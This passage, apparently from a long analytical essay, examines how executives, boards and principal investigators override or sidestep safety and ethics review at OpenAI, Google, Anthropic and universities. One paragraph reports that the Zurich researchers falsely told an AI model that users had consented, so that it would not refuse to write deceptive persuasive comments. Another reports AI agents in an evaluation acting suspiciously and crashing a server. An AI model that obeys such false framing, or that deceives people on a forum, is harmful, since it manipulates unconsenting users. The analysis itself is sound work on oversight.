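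Balesni wrote on X that he believed OpenAI had fired the three safety researchers "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI rejected this on 9 October, saying that the dismissals "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out" and that it never dismisses employees for raising concerns, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026). OpenAI said its investigation had found a significant breach of trust beyond what the three had disclosed. It also praised their willingness to challenge ideas.

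These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Someone whose job is to inform an outside investigator has to share sensitive information, and can break a confidentiality rule in good faith. Much therefore depends on what the rules were that summer. Korbak and colleagues wrote that OpenAI was still developing its policies during the Hugging Face investigation, whereas OpenAI said that the three had violated "clear policies". Both could be right if the company had a clear general policy on confidential documents but no settled exception for METR. OpenAI has not published the policies or the investigation's findings, and the three may not know all of the findings.

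They wrote that they were less worried about their own jobs than about colleagues who could no longer tell what was allowed. They asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety groups. Such guidance would help even if all three deserved dismissal. An engineer who sees three people leave over unspecified dealings with information, and knows that one of them was the contact for an auditor, may well tell the next auditor as little as possible.

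### Retaliation or ordinary management

Retaliation means punishing someone because they objected. An executive who retaliates can usually cite another reason, since almost everyone has broken some rule, and a company that is cutting jobs can always include the reviewers' jobs. But reviewers also commit misconduct, and an objection shouldn't make them impossible to dismiss. To judge whether a dismissal was retaliatory, outsiders can look at its timing, how the company treated comparable staff, and whether anyone still does the reviewers' work.

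Timing is the easiest evidence of retaliation to find, but it is also easy to misread. A dismissal two days after an objection looks worse than one two years later, but the dispute that produced the objection may also have produced real misconduct, in which case the dismissal would closely follow the objection anyway. The treatment of comparable staff is more informative. If engineers who never criticised anything broke the same rule and kept their jobs, the rule was probably not the real reason for the dismissal. However, companies rarely publish disciplinary records. Outsiders can partly see whether the review team survived, but its survival doesn't rule out retaliation, because a leader can punish one reviewer and keep the rest.

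Google ended Gebru's employment within days of her objections. The timing fits retaliation, but she had also raised the possibility of leaving, which gives Google another explanation for it. Google's treatment of comparable staff is better evidence. Nicolas Le Roux, a researcher at Google Brain, said publicly that reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review. His experience suggests that Google held Gebru's paper to an unusual standard, though he was only one researcher and Google may have handled other papers more strictly. The survival of the Ethical AI team is some evidence that Google did not want to end ethics research altogether, but it matters little here because the dispute was about one paper and the person who refused to withdraw it. On balance, it looks as though Google enforced its publication rules selectively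 against a paper it disliked, then used Gebru's conditional offer to leave to remove her quickly. The case for retaliation against Mitchell is weaker, because Google alleged a security breach that it might well have punished in anyone.

The dismissals at OpenAI came about a month after METR's report and the article in The Information, and less than three weeks after Altman publicly promised outside evaluators "employee-level" access. The timing is suspicious, but a leak investigation that began in September could also have ended around then. According to the letter, 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier, and Wang had coined the term "pacing". OpenAI evidently did not dismiss everyone who signed, which supports its claim that employees may speak out. But signing a petition with hundreds of colleagues is much safer than being the person who briefs an investigator.

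OpenAI had also reportedly fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information, which suggests that this was not a new ground for dismissal in 2026. But Aschenbrenner worked on the Superalignment team, and he later said that the document was harmless, that he had shared it with outside researchers for feedback, and that OpenAI had objected to his warning the board about weak security. OpenAI denied that the warning led to his dismissal. His case is therefore of little use as a neutral comparison. A product engineer who shared a similar document would be a better one, but no such case is known.

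Another person dismissed in 2026 was a senior safety executive at OpenAI who had opposed the planned erotica feature. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male colleague because of his sex, which she called "absolutely false", according to KFGO. The alleged misconduct was different, so her case isn't evidence of whether the three broke the rules on information. But an employee who has seen two such disputes in one year may reasonably become more careful, whether or not the accusations were true.

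Korbak and colleagues feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals to end its work with METR or to give outside auditors much less access. OpenAI did not end that work. In November it invited METR and three other groups to work on site, so it was apparently not trying to get rid of METR. The fear about access was closer to what happened. Safety researchers said that the programme fell far short of what OpenAI had promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, was pleased with the choice of groups and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to invite them, but thought the company appeared to be retreating from Altman's promise. OpenAI may have limited access for security reasons unrelated to the three dismissals.

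The evidence of retaliation is therefore weaker here than in Gebru's case, mainly because nobody outside OpenAI has shown that the company treated anyone else more leniently for similar conduct. METR could change that, because it presumably still has whatever Korbak sent it during the investigation and knows whether his colleagues sent similar material and kept their jobs. But METR now works inside OpenAI under an agreement with the company, and would risk losing that access if it told anyone.

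## Replacing the board or changing the rules

A chief executive can dismiss reviewers, but the board can usually dismiss the chief executive. If a review fails, the directors are the last people inside the company with the authority to stop a launch. OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but within five days he was back and three of the four who had removed him were leaving the board. A leader who wants to avoid such a fight can instead change the rule that reviewers apply, so that the project complies and needs no override.

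### Five days in November 2023

OpenAI began as a non-profit in 2015, and in 2023 a non-profit board still controlled the company that sold ChatGPT. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars but had no seat on the board. Under the bylaws, a majority of directors could remove any other director in writing, without a meeting or a warning. Six directors remained after three left earlier that year. Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, worked at OpenAI, and Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner were outside directors.

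On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders removed Altman with five to ten minutes' notice. They announced that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with them but gave no examples. Mira Murati became interim chief executive. Brockman and three senior researchers resigned within hours.

Investors began working to reinstate Altman almost at once. On Saturday, according to The Verge, the directors agreed in principle to resign and let him return, but then let a deadline pass without doing so. On Sunday Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, mediated between the two sides, while Murati and other executives pushed for a new board. The directors instead replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, who had run the streaming site Twitch. By Monday Microsoft had hired Altman and Brockman to lead a new research team, and OpenAI employees were signing a letter in which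 they threatened to quit unless the board resigned. They wrote that Microsoft had assured all of them of jobs. Eventually 745 of the 770 employees signed, including Sutskever, who apologised publicly for his part in the removal.

Altman returned as chief executive on 22 November. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor and Lawrence Summers joined. Altman did not immediately regain his board seat, and he agreed to an investigation by the law firm WilmerHale. In March 2024 the investigators concluded that his conduct "did not mandate removal", and he rejoined the board. The New Yorker later wrote that nobody had released a written report, although many employees had expected one.

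OpenAI's summary of the investigation attributed the removal to a loss of trust, not to concerns about product safety. In May 2024 Toner gave several reasons, including that Altman had misinformed the directors about the company's few formal safety processes. She was presumably referring to the disputed approvals by the Deployment Safety Board. The two accounts are compatible, because directors can stop trusting someone who misreports a safety review without believing that any particular product is dangerous.

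### Why the directors gave way

The directors had the legal power to keep Altman out throughout the dispute, and no court or investor overruled them. But by the last day, using that power would have left them in charge of a company with almost no staff.

One explanation is that money and loyalty to Altman defeated the board. The investment firm Thrive Capital was about to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and Altman's removal put the sale at risk. Microsoft had offered employees jobs, so they could threaten to leave with little risk. Toner said that many employees feared retaliation if they did not support Altman. If so, not all of the 745 employees who signed the letter wanted him back.

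The other explanation is that the directors lost support they could have had. An employee who cared about safety knew only that the board had dismissed a popular chief executive for an unspecified lack of candour. An internal memo ruled out malfeasance, and Shear denied that the cause was a disagreement about safety. Yet the directors had specific evidence. According to The New Yorker, Sutskever and others had compiled a dossier of about 70 pages that accused Altman of a consistent pattern of lying. Toner has said the directors kept their plans secret because they expected Altman to do everything he could to stop them. That might justify silence before the removal, but it doesn't explain why they said so little afterwards.

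A better explanation to the staff might not have been enough. Sutskever had helped compile the dossier and Murati had raised concerns about Altman herself, so both already knew the reasons for removing him. Both still ended up supporting his return, probably because they thought OpenAI would otherwise collapse. But the directors had made a collapse more likely by surprising Microsoft and appointing an interim chief executive who wanted Altman back.

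On balance, the money and the job offers gave employees the power to defeat the board, and the board's silence gave them little reason not to use it. If the directors had published their evidence on the Friday, perhaps a third of the staff would have hesitated to sign, though that is a guess, and a divided staff would have been a much weaker threat. Either way, the episode showed that a board needs more than the votes to remove a chief executive if the staff can leave with him.

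### A committee that can halt a release

The new board created a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 to make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024). Altman was a member, so he helped to judge the company he ran as chief executive. OpenAI later added Zico Kolter, head of the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. That September, Altman left the committee and Kolter became its chair.

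OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 gave the committee firmer powers. OpenAI wanted a more conventional corporate structure to help it raise money, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware could object because a charity controlled the business. The business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls the company and received a stake of about 26%, then worth $130 billion, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025).

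The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out the state's conditions. The Foundation's board appoints and can remove the company's directors. On safety and security, those directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The committee belongs to the Foundation and has "an effective approval right" over what the company does in this area. It can halt a release even when the model passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds. Its chair may not be a director of the company but may attend all its board meetings.

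On paper, OpenAI has a binding review above its staff's advisory one. The attorney general can also take a dispute about the memorandum to court in San Francisco, whereas in 2023 the directors had no outside authority behind them. But the memorandum allows the Foundation to make material changes to the committee's powers without the attorney general's consent, as long as it notifies him in advance.

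It is also unclear how far the approval right extends. OpenAI has not publicly described what it counts as a safety and security decision, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that campaigned against the restructuring. The contract that sets out the right would settle this, but OpenAI has not published it.

The coalition also reports the best evidence that the committee has used its power. Kolter testified in Musk's lawsuit that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models", and that requests for more data had delayed other releases. He said that nobody had pushed back. His testimony was sworn and firsthand, but he was describing his own committee's work. His wording suggests that the committee asked and the company agreed, so the testimony doesn't show what would happen if the company refused. Still, delaying a model by a few weeks is a much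 smaller step than dismissing a chief executive, and employees are unlikely to resign over it.

The attack on Hugging Face was a harder test. Not For Private Gain reports that on 27 June 2026 OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity by AI agents to one of the company's evaluations, but advised that stopping the evaluation "was not required". OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July, after patching a server that the agents had crashed. Nobody has said publicly whether the committee knew about any of this at the time. OpenAI has said the committee is overseeing the investigation. The coalition found no sign that the committee, whose members are part-time directors, had its own staff for such work. It may have staff that OpenAI hasn't mentioned, but without them the directors would have to rely on the company to tell them when something had gone wrong.

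### Two directors out of eleven

The Foundation is supposed to control the company, but almost the same people sit on both boards. At first, Kolter was the only Foundation director who did not also sit on the company's board. Both states required at least one more such director within a year, and the Delaware Department of Justice published this condition in *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). OpenAI did not respond when a reporter asked in 2025 what other safeguards would keep the Foundation independent.

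OpenAI filled the second place on 9 September 2026 with Paul Christiano, who had led its alignment research until 2021 and later evaluated AI models for the US government. He joined the Safety and Security Committee and became a non-voting observer on the company's board, according to the OpenAI Foundation. He kept his government post but will recuse himself there from all matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

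In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to bring the risk of losing control of AI down to an acceptable level. He added that he was neither endorsing nor criticising OpenAI's safety practices by joining, and that outsiders should judge the company by "externally verifiable behavior and results". Little of the committee's work is public, so it is difficult to judge that way.

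The *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment by campaigners, points out that nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board. It calls Christiano's appointment the bare minimum and suggests that OpenAI timed it for publicity after the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI did add only the one director that the memorandum required, but it did so several weeks before the deadline, and a company interested only in publicity could have chosen someone less worried about AI than Christiano.

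The overlap between the two boards is a stronger criticism than the timing. The other nine directors sit on both, so they have to protect the mission on one and take an interest in the company's success on the other. To address this conflict, the memorandum requires annual training and lets directors consider only the mission in safety decisions. It also requires most of the company's directors to be independent, but lets the company's board decide who qualifies. To replace the company's directors over a safety dispute, Kolter and Christiano would need votes from at least four of those nine.

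Even Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called the outcome a substantial improvement on OpenAI's first proposal, though still contrary to its charitable mission. But the pressures of 2023 remain, because employees and investors own most of the company and could lose a lot of money if the Foundation's board used its full powers.

### Google's list of things it would not build

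Changing a rule attracts less attention than fighting a board, and is often justified. Suppose the company with the companion chatbot has a rule that the bot may not launch until its age check lets through fewer than one child in a hundred. In testing a month before launch, the check lets through one in eight, and the head of product proposes that the rule should require "reasonable" age checks instead. The engineers have found nothing wrong with the test, so the new wording would only turn a failure into a pass. If they had found that the test used unrepresentative photographs, they would have good grounds to replace it, even at that late stage.

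The head of product might also argue that children who are turned away will use a competitor's bot, which has no age check. That may be true, and it would be a reason to change the rule even though nobody has learned anything new about the bot. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all made versions of this argument.

Google published AI principles in 2018 that listed applications it would not pursue, after thousands of employees protested against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage. Google ruled out weapons, surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms, and technologies whose purpose contravened international law and human rights. It also ruled out technologies likely to cause overall harm, but allowed itself to proceed if it believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. Google warned that the list might evolve.

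In February 2025 Google removed the whole list. Under its new principles, the company commits to human oversight, due diligence, respect for international law and human rights, and AI whose likely benefits substantially outweigh its foreseeable risks. This weighing of benefits against risks, which previously qualified one exclusion, now applies to weapons as well. Two executives, James Manyika and Demis Hassabis, announced the change without saying whether Google's directors had voted on it. They cited global competition for AI leadership and argued that democracies should lead in AI.

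Nobody outside Google could enforce either version. Inside the company, though, a reviewer could once reject a weapons project by pointing to the list, and an executive who went ahead would have been breaking a public promise. Now the reviewer has to persuade the executive that the risks are too high. Manyika and Hassabis said the competition had changed. They did not claim to have learned that AI weapons were less dangerous than Google had thought in 2018. Someone can still reasonably believe that democratic countries need such weapons and that Google should help to build them.

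### OpenAI's exception for competitors' releases

Under the first version of its Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, OpenAI could release only models whose risk it rated medium or lower after safeguards. The framework made no exception for what other companies did.

Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may lower its own safety requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presents this as a response to "shifts in the frontier landscape". The company must first rigorously confirm the release and judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and stay more protective than the competitor.

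These conditions are fairly strict, and OpenAI wrote them when it did not think any of its models could yet cause severe harm. Fortune (2025) reported that critics still objected to the clause. A weakness is that the least careful company sets the standard. If a competitor releases a model with almost no safeguards, OpenAI could remove most of its own and still be more protective. The only remaining constraint would be OpenAI's own judgement about overall risk.

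The framework may also let competitors' releases affect a decision without any announcement. OpenAI has the Safety Advisory Group consider the "baseline risk" from other companies' models when it judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. The group might approve weaker safeguards on that basis and treat this as an ordinary assessment, and the conditions on the exception would then not apply.

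Changes to the framework go through the same approval process as releases, so a leader who doesn't want to override a finding can approve a new rule instead.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's earlier rules contained a stronger promise than either of these. From 2023, its Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The commitment applied regardless of what other developers did.

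Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect in February 2026, separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic still promises to maintain its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons, and now publishes reports on its models' risks every three to six months. But it "cannot commit" to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own, and it describes its new safety goals as public targets rather than hard commitments.

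Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model if it is clearly ahead of every competitor, or if all its competitors at that level have strong safety measures and its own fall short of theirs. It makes no such promise for a close race against a careless competitor. Anthropic considers that situation likely enough to prepare for, and its executives would then be under the most pressure to continue.

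In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. Its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and one company might be unable to meet the highest requirements alone. As an example of the third, it cited a report by the research organisation RAND which found that the strictest standard for protecting models from theft was "currently not possible". The first reason comes from experience with the rule and would justify revising it even if Anthropic had no competitors. The third is reasonable too, but a company that promises to pause if it can't meet a requirement has already allowed for that possibility. The competitive argument, that less careful developers would set the pace if Anthropic stopped alone, might well be right, but it was also foreseeable in 2023.

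A personal post by someone at Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, points out that the company could always revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many outsiders who followed the subject closely believed Anthropic had broken its commitments. Both descriptions are fair. Anthropic followed its procedure, under which the chief executive and a designated safety officer propose a change and the board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial stake in the company. But a promise to pause unless circumstances change is much weaker than the promise many readers thought Anthropic had made.

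Anthropic says it restructured the policy before reaching the higher levels, but it was getting close to at least one threshold. According to its version history (Anthropic, 2026), the company concluded on 10 February 2026, two weeks before the new version, that its latest model could not yet automate AI research enough to trigger extra requirements, but that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder. To its credit, it published a report on the risk of sabotage by that model anyway.

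Anthropic made smaller changes even closer to the time when a rule would apply. It had promised to define its tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below, but dropped this promise in March 2025 because it thought the capabilities did not fall neatly into levels. In May it narrowed its security standard for the next level, which no longer had to stop sophisticated employees from stealing a model, and put that level's safeguards into effect the same month. Anthropic said that a few employees capable of theft added little to the risks the standard was meant to address. The reasoning may be sound, but Anthropic should expect people to doubt it because the requirement was about to take effect.

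Some revisions strengthened oversight. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the Trust the power to request outside review of the company's risk reports and to approve the company's choice of reviewers. An earlier change seems to loosen the rules but was probably an improvement. After finishing a round of tests three days late, Anthropic extended the interval between rounds from three months to six because the short deadline had encouraged rushed testing. The company itself disclosed that it had missed the deadline.

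### The rule for critical models

OpenAI faced a more immediate version of the problem in August 2026. Its framework requires the company to halt further development if a model reaches "Critical" capability, until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard, but the 2025 text contained no such standard. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level.

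On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that the company's forthcoming model, Astra, might be Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI paused some training and began rewriting the framework. According to Not For Private Gain, it restarted its largest training run on 28 August, though it is not clear whether this run involved Astra. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating, the first the company had given any model. By then OpenAI had described new safeguards, such as isolated testing environments and closer monitoring, but the framework still had no standard for Critical models.

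OpenAI can argue that it complied, since the framework required it to specify safeguards and it did. The extra monitoring also added about 20% in computing overhead, according to Constantin, which a company that only wanted to get round its own rule would hardly have accepted. But OpenAI was deciding what the standard should be when it already had a model that had to meet it. If it had written the standard in 2025, the Safety Advisory Group could have compared Astra's safeguards with a standard written without Astra in mind.

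## Principal investigators and university ethics review

A principal investigator (PI) at a university usually can't rewrite the rules for ethics review, as a company can, because the university or the government sets them. In the United States, a PI who starts a study without required approval from an institutional review board (IRB) breaks federal regulations. A PI who expects a difficult review is therefore more likely to influence what the committee sees, or to run a study outside its authority.

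### What a PI controls

A PI writes the protocol, which describes to the ethics committee who will take part in a study, what will happen to them and what could go wrong. The university formally receives the grant, but the PI decides how to spend most of it and which data to collect. The PI also has the main say in who is named as an author on the papers. Doctoral students and junior researchers depend on the PI for their pay, their references and sometimes their visas.

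Suppose a PI tests whether a companion chatbot helps lonely students. The protocol promises that someone will read every conversation within a day and step in if a participant mentions self-harm. Two months later, the doctoral student who reads the conversations is a week behind. The committee approved daily checks and will assume they are happening unless someone reports the delay. The student could report it, but needs a reference from the PI in the spring. The PI may not be hiding the delay, and may sincerely expect the student to catch up by Friday.

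University committees depend heavily on what researchers tell them. Knight, Shibani and Vincent (2024), in *Ethical AI governance*, note that committees judge the documents applicants submit, then monitor projects mostly through the applicants' own periodic reports or complaints from participants. They studied AI-related ethics applications at a single institution and concluded that existing committees can handle such research effectively. However, applications can't reveal much about projects whose researchers never applied or later departed from what they had promised.

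### Ethicists inside large research projects

Some US funders try to address this problem by requiring large AI projects to include ethicists, who can see the work as it happens. Researchers interviewed 17 people from two federally funded biomedical AI consortia with this requirement. Most were ethicists, social scientists or data scientists, and one was a programme officer at a funding agency.

In one consortium, the lead PI's university held the main grant and the other institutions were subcontractors. An interviewee from the consortium wanted to discuss technical ways to control who could use the data. The idea was "off the table" because the PI had already promised the funder that the data would be completely open. Colleagues objected that this was hardly interdisciplinary, but the PI had the authority to decide. Open data benefits other scientists, and another interviewee warned about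 the harm of withholding too much, but the PI had settled the question in the grant application before the ethicists could argue about it.

Funding also came late. One team wanted a council of community members to advise on data collection but had to wait a year for the budget, and by then collection had begun. Other ethicists held office hours, but hardly anyone brought them an ethical question. The funder sometimes replaced a project's ethics team with a higher-scoring one from an unsuccessful application, and the new team inherited a plan it had not helped write. The researchers call this "widget-ization", meaning the treatment of ethics as a part that can be plugged in or swapped.

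Funding agencies contributed to this too. They tied continued funding to data-collection milestones, so a PI who paused collection to settle an ethical dispute could endanger the whole project. Ethicists had more influence when the lead PI was committed to the ethics work, and one said they had stayed engaged because of this support. Seventeen interviews are too few to establish how common either experience is, but the accounts closely resemble what ethics staff in companies told interviewers about depending on sympathetic product managers.

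The most junior people are probably in the weakest position. *When There's no Fun in Funding*, a guest post on the philosophy website Daily Nous, describes a hypothetical doctoral student, loosely based on other scholars' work, whose project team promises to act on his ethical recommendations and then ignores them. A real student in that position would have little to gain by complaining, since he would still need the team's cooperation to finish his thesis.

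### What an IRB may review

The main US regulation on research ethics is called the Common Rule because many federal agencies share it. It covers research on human subjects that a federal agency conducts, funds or otherwise regulates, and many universities apply similar standards to their other research. The text is in the US Department of Health and Human Services' *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018).

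The rule defines a human subject as a living individual "about whom" a researcher obtains information, either by intervening in the person's life or communicating with them, or by using private information that identifies them. Information counts as private if people could reasonably expect that nobody was recording it, or that it would not become public.

Much AI research has no human subjects in the legal sense. For example, a PI could download ten million public social media posts and train a model to guess which writers are depressed. Because the posts are public and the PI has not contacted the writers, the IRB may have nothing to review.

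If the data does count as private, the study involves human subjects but may still be exempt from most of the rule's requirements. One exemption covers identifiable private information that is publicly available. Another covers information that the researcher records without identifying anyone, as long as the researcher does not contact the people or try to work out who they are. The rule doesn't specify who decides whether a study is exempt. HHS has advised universities not to leave the decision to the researcher, for much the same reason that a company should not let its head of product decide whether a chatbot needs review.

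IRBs also have little power over harm to society. Under the rule, they should not consider the "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research". If the depression study did reach an IRB, its members could ask how the PI would keep the posts secure, but they should not reject the study because insurers might use the model to turn people away. The restriction usefully prevents a committee from blocking a study of immigration or policing because its members dislike the policies that the results might support. But it leaves out people who never took part in the research, and they may suffer most of the harm from an AI system.

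When a study falls under the rule and is not exempt, the IRB has powers that few corporate reviewers have. It can demand changes, reject the study, send someone to observe it, or suspend it if the researchers break the IRB's conditions or a participant suffers unexpected serious harm. The IRB must have at least five members, including one from outside the institution, and members may not review projects in which they have a conflict of interest. A single experienced member can approve some low-risk studies, but only the full committee can reject a study.

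Under section 46.112 of the regulations, university officials may refuse research that the IRB has approved, but they "may not approve the research if it has not been approved by an IRB". eCFR's *§ 225.112 Review by Institution* has the same wording in a different agency's regulations, as they stood in 2026. A dean who thinks the IRB is too cautious can urge the PI to revise the protocol, or perhaps appoint less cautious members the next year, but can't approve the research in the IRB's place. OpenAI's chief executive has roughly that power over the company's Safety Advisory Group.

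Federal agencies can enforce the rule through funding. Universities may not spend federal funds on human-subjects research that does not comply, and an agency can suspend or end its support for a project. When a PI applies for another grant, the agency may also consider whether he or she has seriously failed to protect research subjects before. This may matter most to PIs, because their careers depend on winning grants.

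HHS said in its 2026 regulatory plan that it was considering changes to the Common Rule to modernise and simplify it. According to *ממשל טראמפ מתכנן הקלות בפיקוח על מחקרים בבני אדם* (בליזובסקי, 2026), an article on an Israeli science site, the changes would widen the exemptions for some low-risk research and make it easier to make trivial changes to a protocol. HHS says this would let committees concentrate on riskier studies, but acknowledges that some research would get less oversight. As of early October 2026, it had not published the full text of the new exemptions. Researchers have reason to complain about paperwork, but a PI who decides alone that a change is trivial could alter a study substantially without review.

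### Facebook's experiment on users' moods

For one week in January 2012, Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 users, showing some fewer of their friends' cheerful posts and others fewer gloomy ones. Adam Kramer of Facebook published the results in June 2014 with Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock, who had worked on the study at Cornell University. People who saw fewer cheerful posts used fewer positive words themselves, by about one word in a thousand. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock argued that users had consented by accepting Facebook's data policy. Many users were furious anyway, because nobody had told them about the experiment.

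Cornell's IRB decided that it did not need to review Facebook's experiment, although early news coverage gave the impression that the board had approved it. Cornell explained that Facebook had run the experiment independently and that the university's researchers had seen only the results, never data about identifiable users. The journal that published the paper later printed an expression of concern about consent and users' chance to opt out, but noted that Facebook, as a private company, had not been obliged to follow the Common Rule.

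The IRB's decision looks odd because the paper credits all three authors with designing the research. If Hancock helped design an experiment on 689,003 people, ordinary readers would probably say that he took part in it. Under federal guidance, though, helping with the design isn't enough to make a university "engaged" in such research. Generally, its staff must intervene with the subjects, communicate with them or obtain identifiable private data. So Cornell probably applied the rules correctly, and the fault lay in the rules, which let a company do the part requiring review while academics did the rest.

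No PI overruled a committee in this case. Some scholars argued at the time that an IRB could properly have approved the study without full consent, because the risk was small. The rule allows this if the research could not practicably be done otherwise and other conditions are met. A review might still have led the researchers to tell users about the experiment afterwards, or to exclude children.

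Kramer apologised for the way the paper described the research and for any anxiety it caused, and said his team had been working on better internal review since 2012. In October 2014, Facebook announced new procedures for reviewing its research. AI researchers elsewhere can still use an arrangement like the one with Cornell. For example, a PI who wants to know how a chatbot changes people's opinions can help a company plan the test and let the company run it.

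### Minnesota's flawed Linux patches

In August 2020 Kangjie Lu, an assistant professor at the University of Minnesota, and his doctoral student Qiushi Wu tested whether someone could sneak security flaws into Linux, the open-source operating system that runs much of the internet. They used false names to email volunteers who maintain the code and offer them small fixes that would have introduced new weaknesses. They planned to keep the flawed code out of Linux by warning a maintainer as soon as one accepted a fix, and they said that none of it got in.

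Lu and Wu did not consult the IRB before the experiment because they believed they were studying a process, not people. After other researchers criticised a summary of the work that November, they went to the IRB, which decided that the work was not human research and gave them what they described as an exemption letter. By then the experiment was over, so the IRB could no longer protect the maintainers, and any other decision would have meant telling Lu that he had already broken the rules.

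The words "about whom" in the federal definition give Lu and the IRB some support. If the researchers only wanted to learn whether the review process would catch a flaw, perhaps they collected no information about anyone in particular. But the process consisted of people reading emails, and the experiment measured whether those people could be fooled. If the maintainers were human subjects, the exemption for brief, harmless behavioural experiments would not have covered the study, because it excludes deception unless participants agree in advance to be misled. The IRB would then have had to consider whether to waive consent.

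Lu could have asked the leaders of the Linux project for permission without warning each maintainer, much as a company's management can agree to a test of its security. He and his colleagues later apologised for not consulting the community. They said they had feared that maintainers who knew would look out for the flawed patches. They withdrew the paper in April 2021, after Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading Linux developer, stopped accepting contributions from the university. Developers had come to suspect the university's other work too, and spent weeks rechecking more than 400 earlier contributions, most of which were sound.

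The PI bypassed review, apparently in good faith, and IRB staff later agreed with the PI's reading of the rule. The committee seems to have misjudged the case by treating the maintainers as part of the software. The rule was binding, but that did not prevent the bypass, because a PI can easily decide that a rule doesn't apply, and the committee may not find out until somebody reads the results.

### Zurich's AI persuaders on Reddit

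Researchers at the University of Zurich spent four months testing whether AI could change people's minds on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. According to The Decoder, their accounts posted 1,783 AI-written comments without other users knowing. The accounts claimed invented identities, including a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, 404 Media reported in *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*.

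Unlike the committees at Cornell and Minnesota, the ethics committee of Zurich's Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences was consulted in advance. It reviewed the plan in April 2024 as one of four studies in a larger project on whether AI could reduce political polarisation, a university spokesperson told Retraction Watch. The committee called the study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible, and comply fully with the platform's rules.

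The researchers were free to ignore this advice. The committee's assessments are recommendations and "not legally binding", the university said in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. Ho (2025) reports that university spokesperson Nyfeler said the researchers themselves were responsible for carrying out the project. The team did not tell users about the experiment until it was over, and broke a forum rule against undisclosed AI comments.

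In this case, the project team overrode an advisory review. The forum's moderators also alleged that the researchers bypassed the committee, which had considered arguments based on people's values, by switching to arguments personalised to each user without consulting it again. The change mattered because personalisation meant using AI to infer facts about users, such as their age, sex and political views, from their earlier posts, and even people who enjoy arguing with strangers might object to that.

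The researchers also falsely told the AI model in its instructions that the users had given informed consent and donated their data, so it did not need to worry about ethics or privacy, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. They presumably wanted to keep the model from refusing, which would mean they bypassed its safeguards as well as the committee's advice.

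The researchers acknowledged breaking the forum's rules, but argued that the study was important enough to justify it. They said they had followed ethical principles and protected users' safety and privacy. Their argument has some force, because people who want to manipulate voters won't ask for consent, and an experiment in which everyone knows about the bots may not show how well secret ones work. But the committee had heard the case for the study before giving its advice, and the forum's users bore the risk without a chance to weigh it.

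According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the university gave the PI a warning but stood by its approval of the study and considered the risks minimal. Reddit threatened legal action, and the researchers decided not to publish their results. The ethics committee said it would review such studies more strictly and coordinate with online communities beforehand.

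At a US university under the Common Rule, the same study would probably have needed an IRB's approval, because the researchers interacted with people and deceived them. The PI could not lawfully have gone ahead without it. But an IRB that shared Zurich's view of the risks might have waived consent and let the experiment proceed. Giving the committee binding power would have helped the people on the forum only if it had been willing to require the researchers to follow its advice.

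### Oxford asks its researchers

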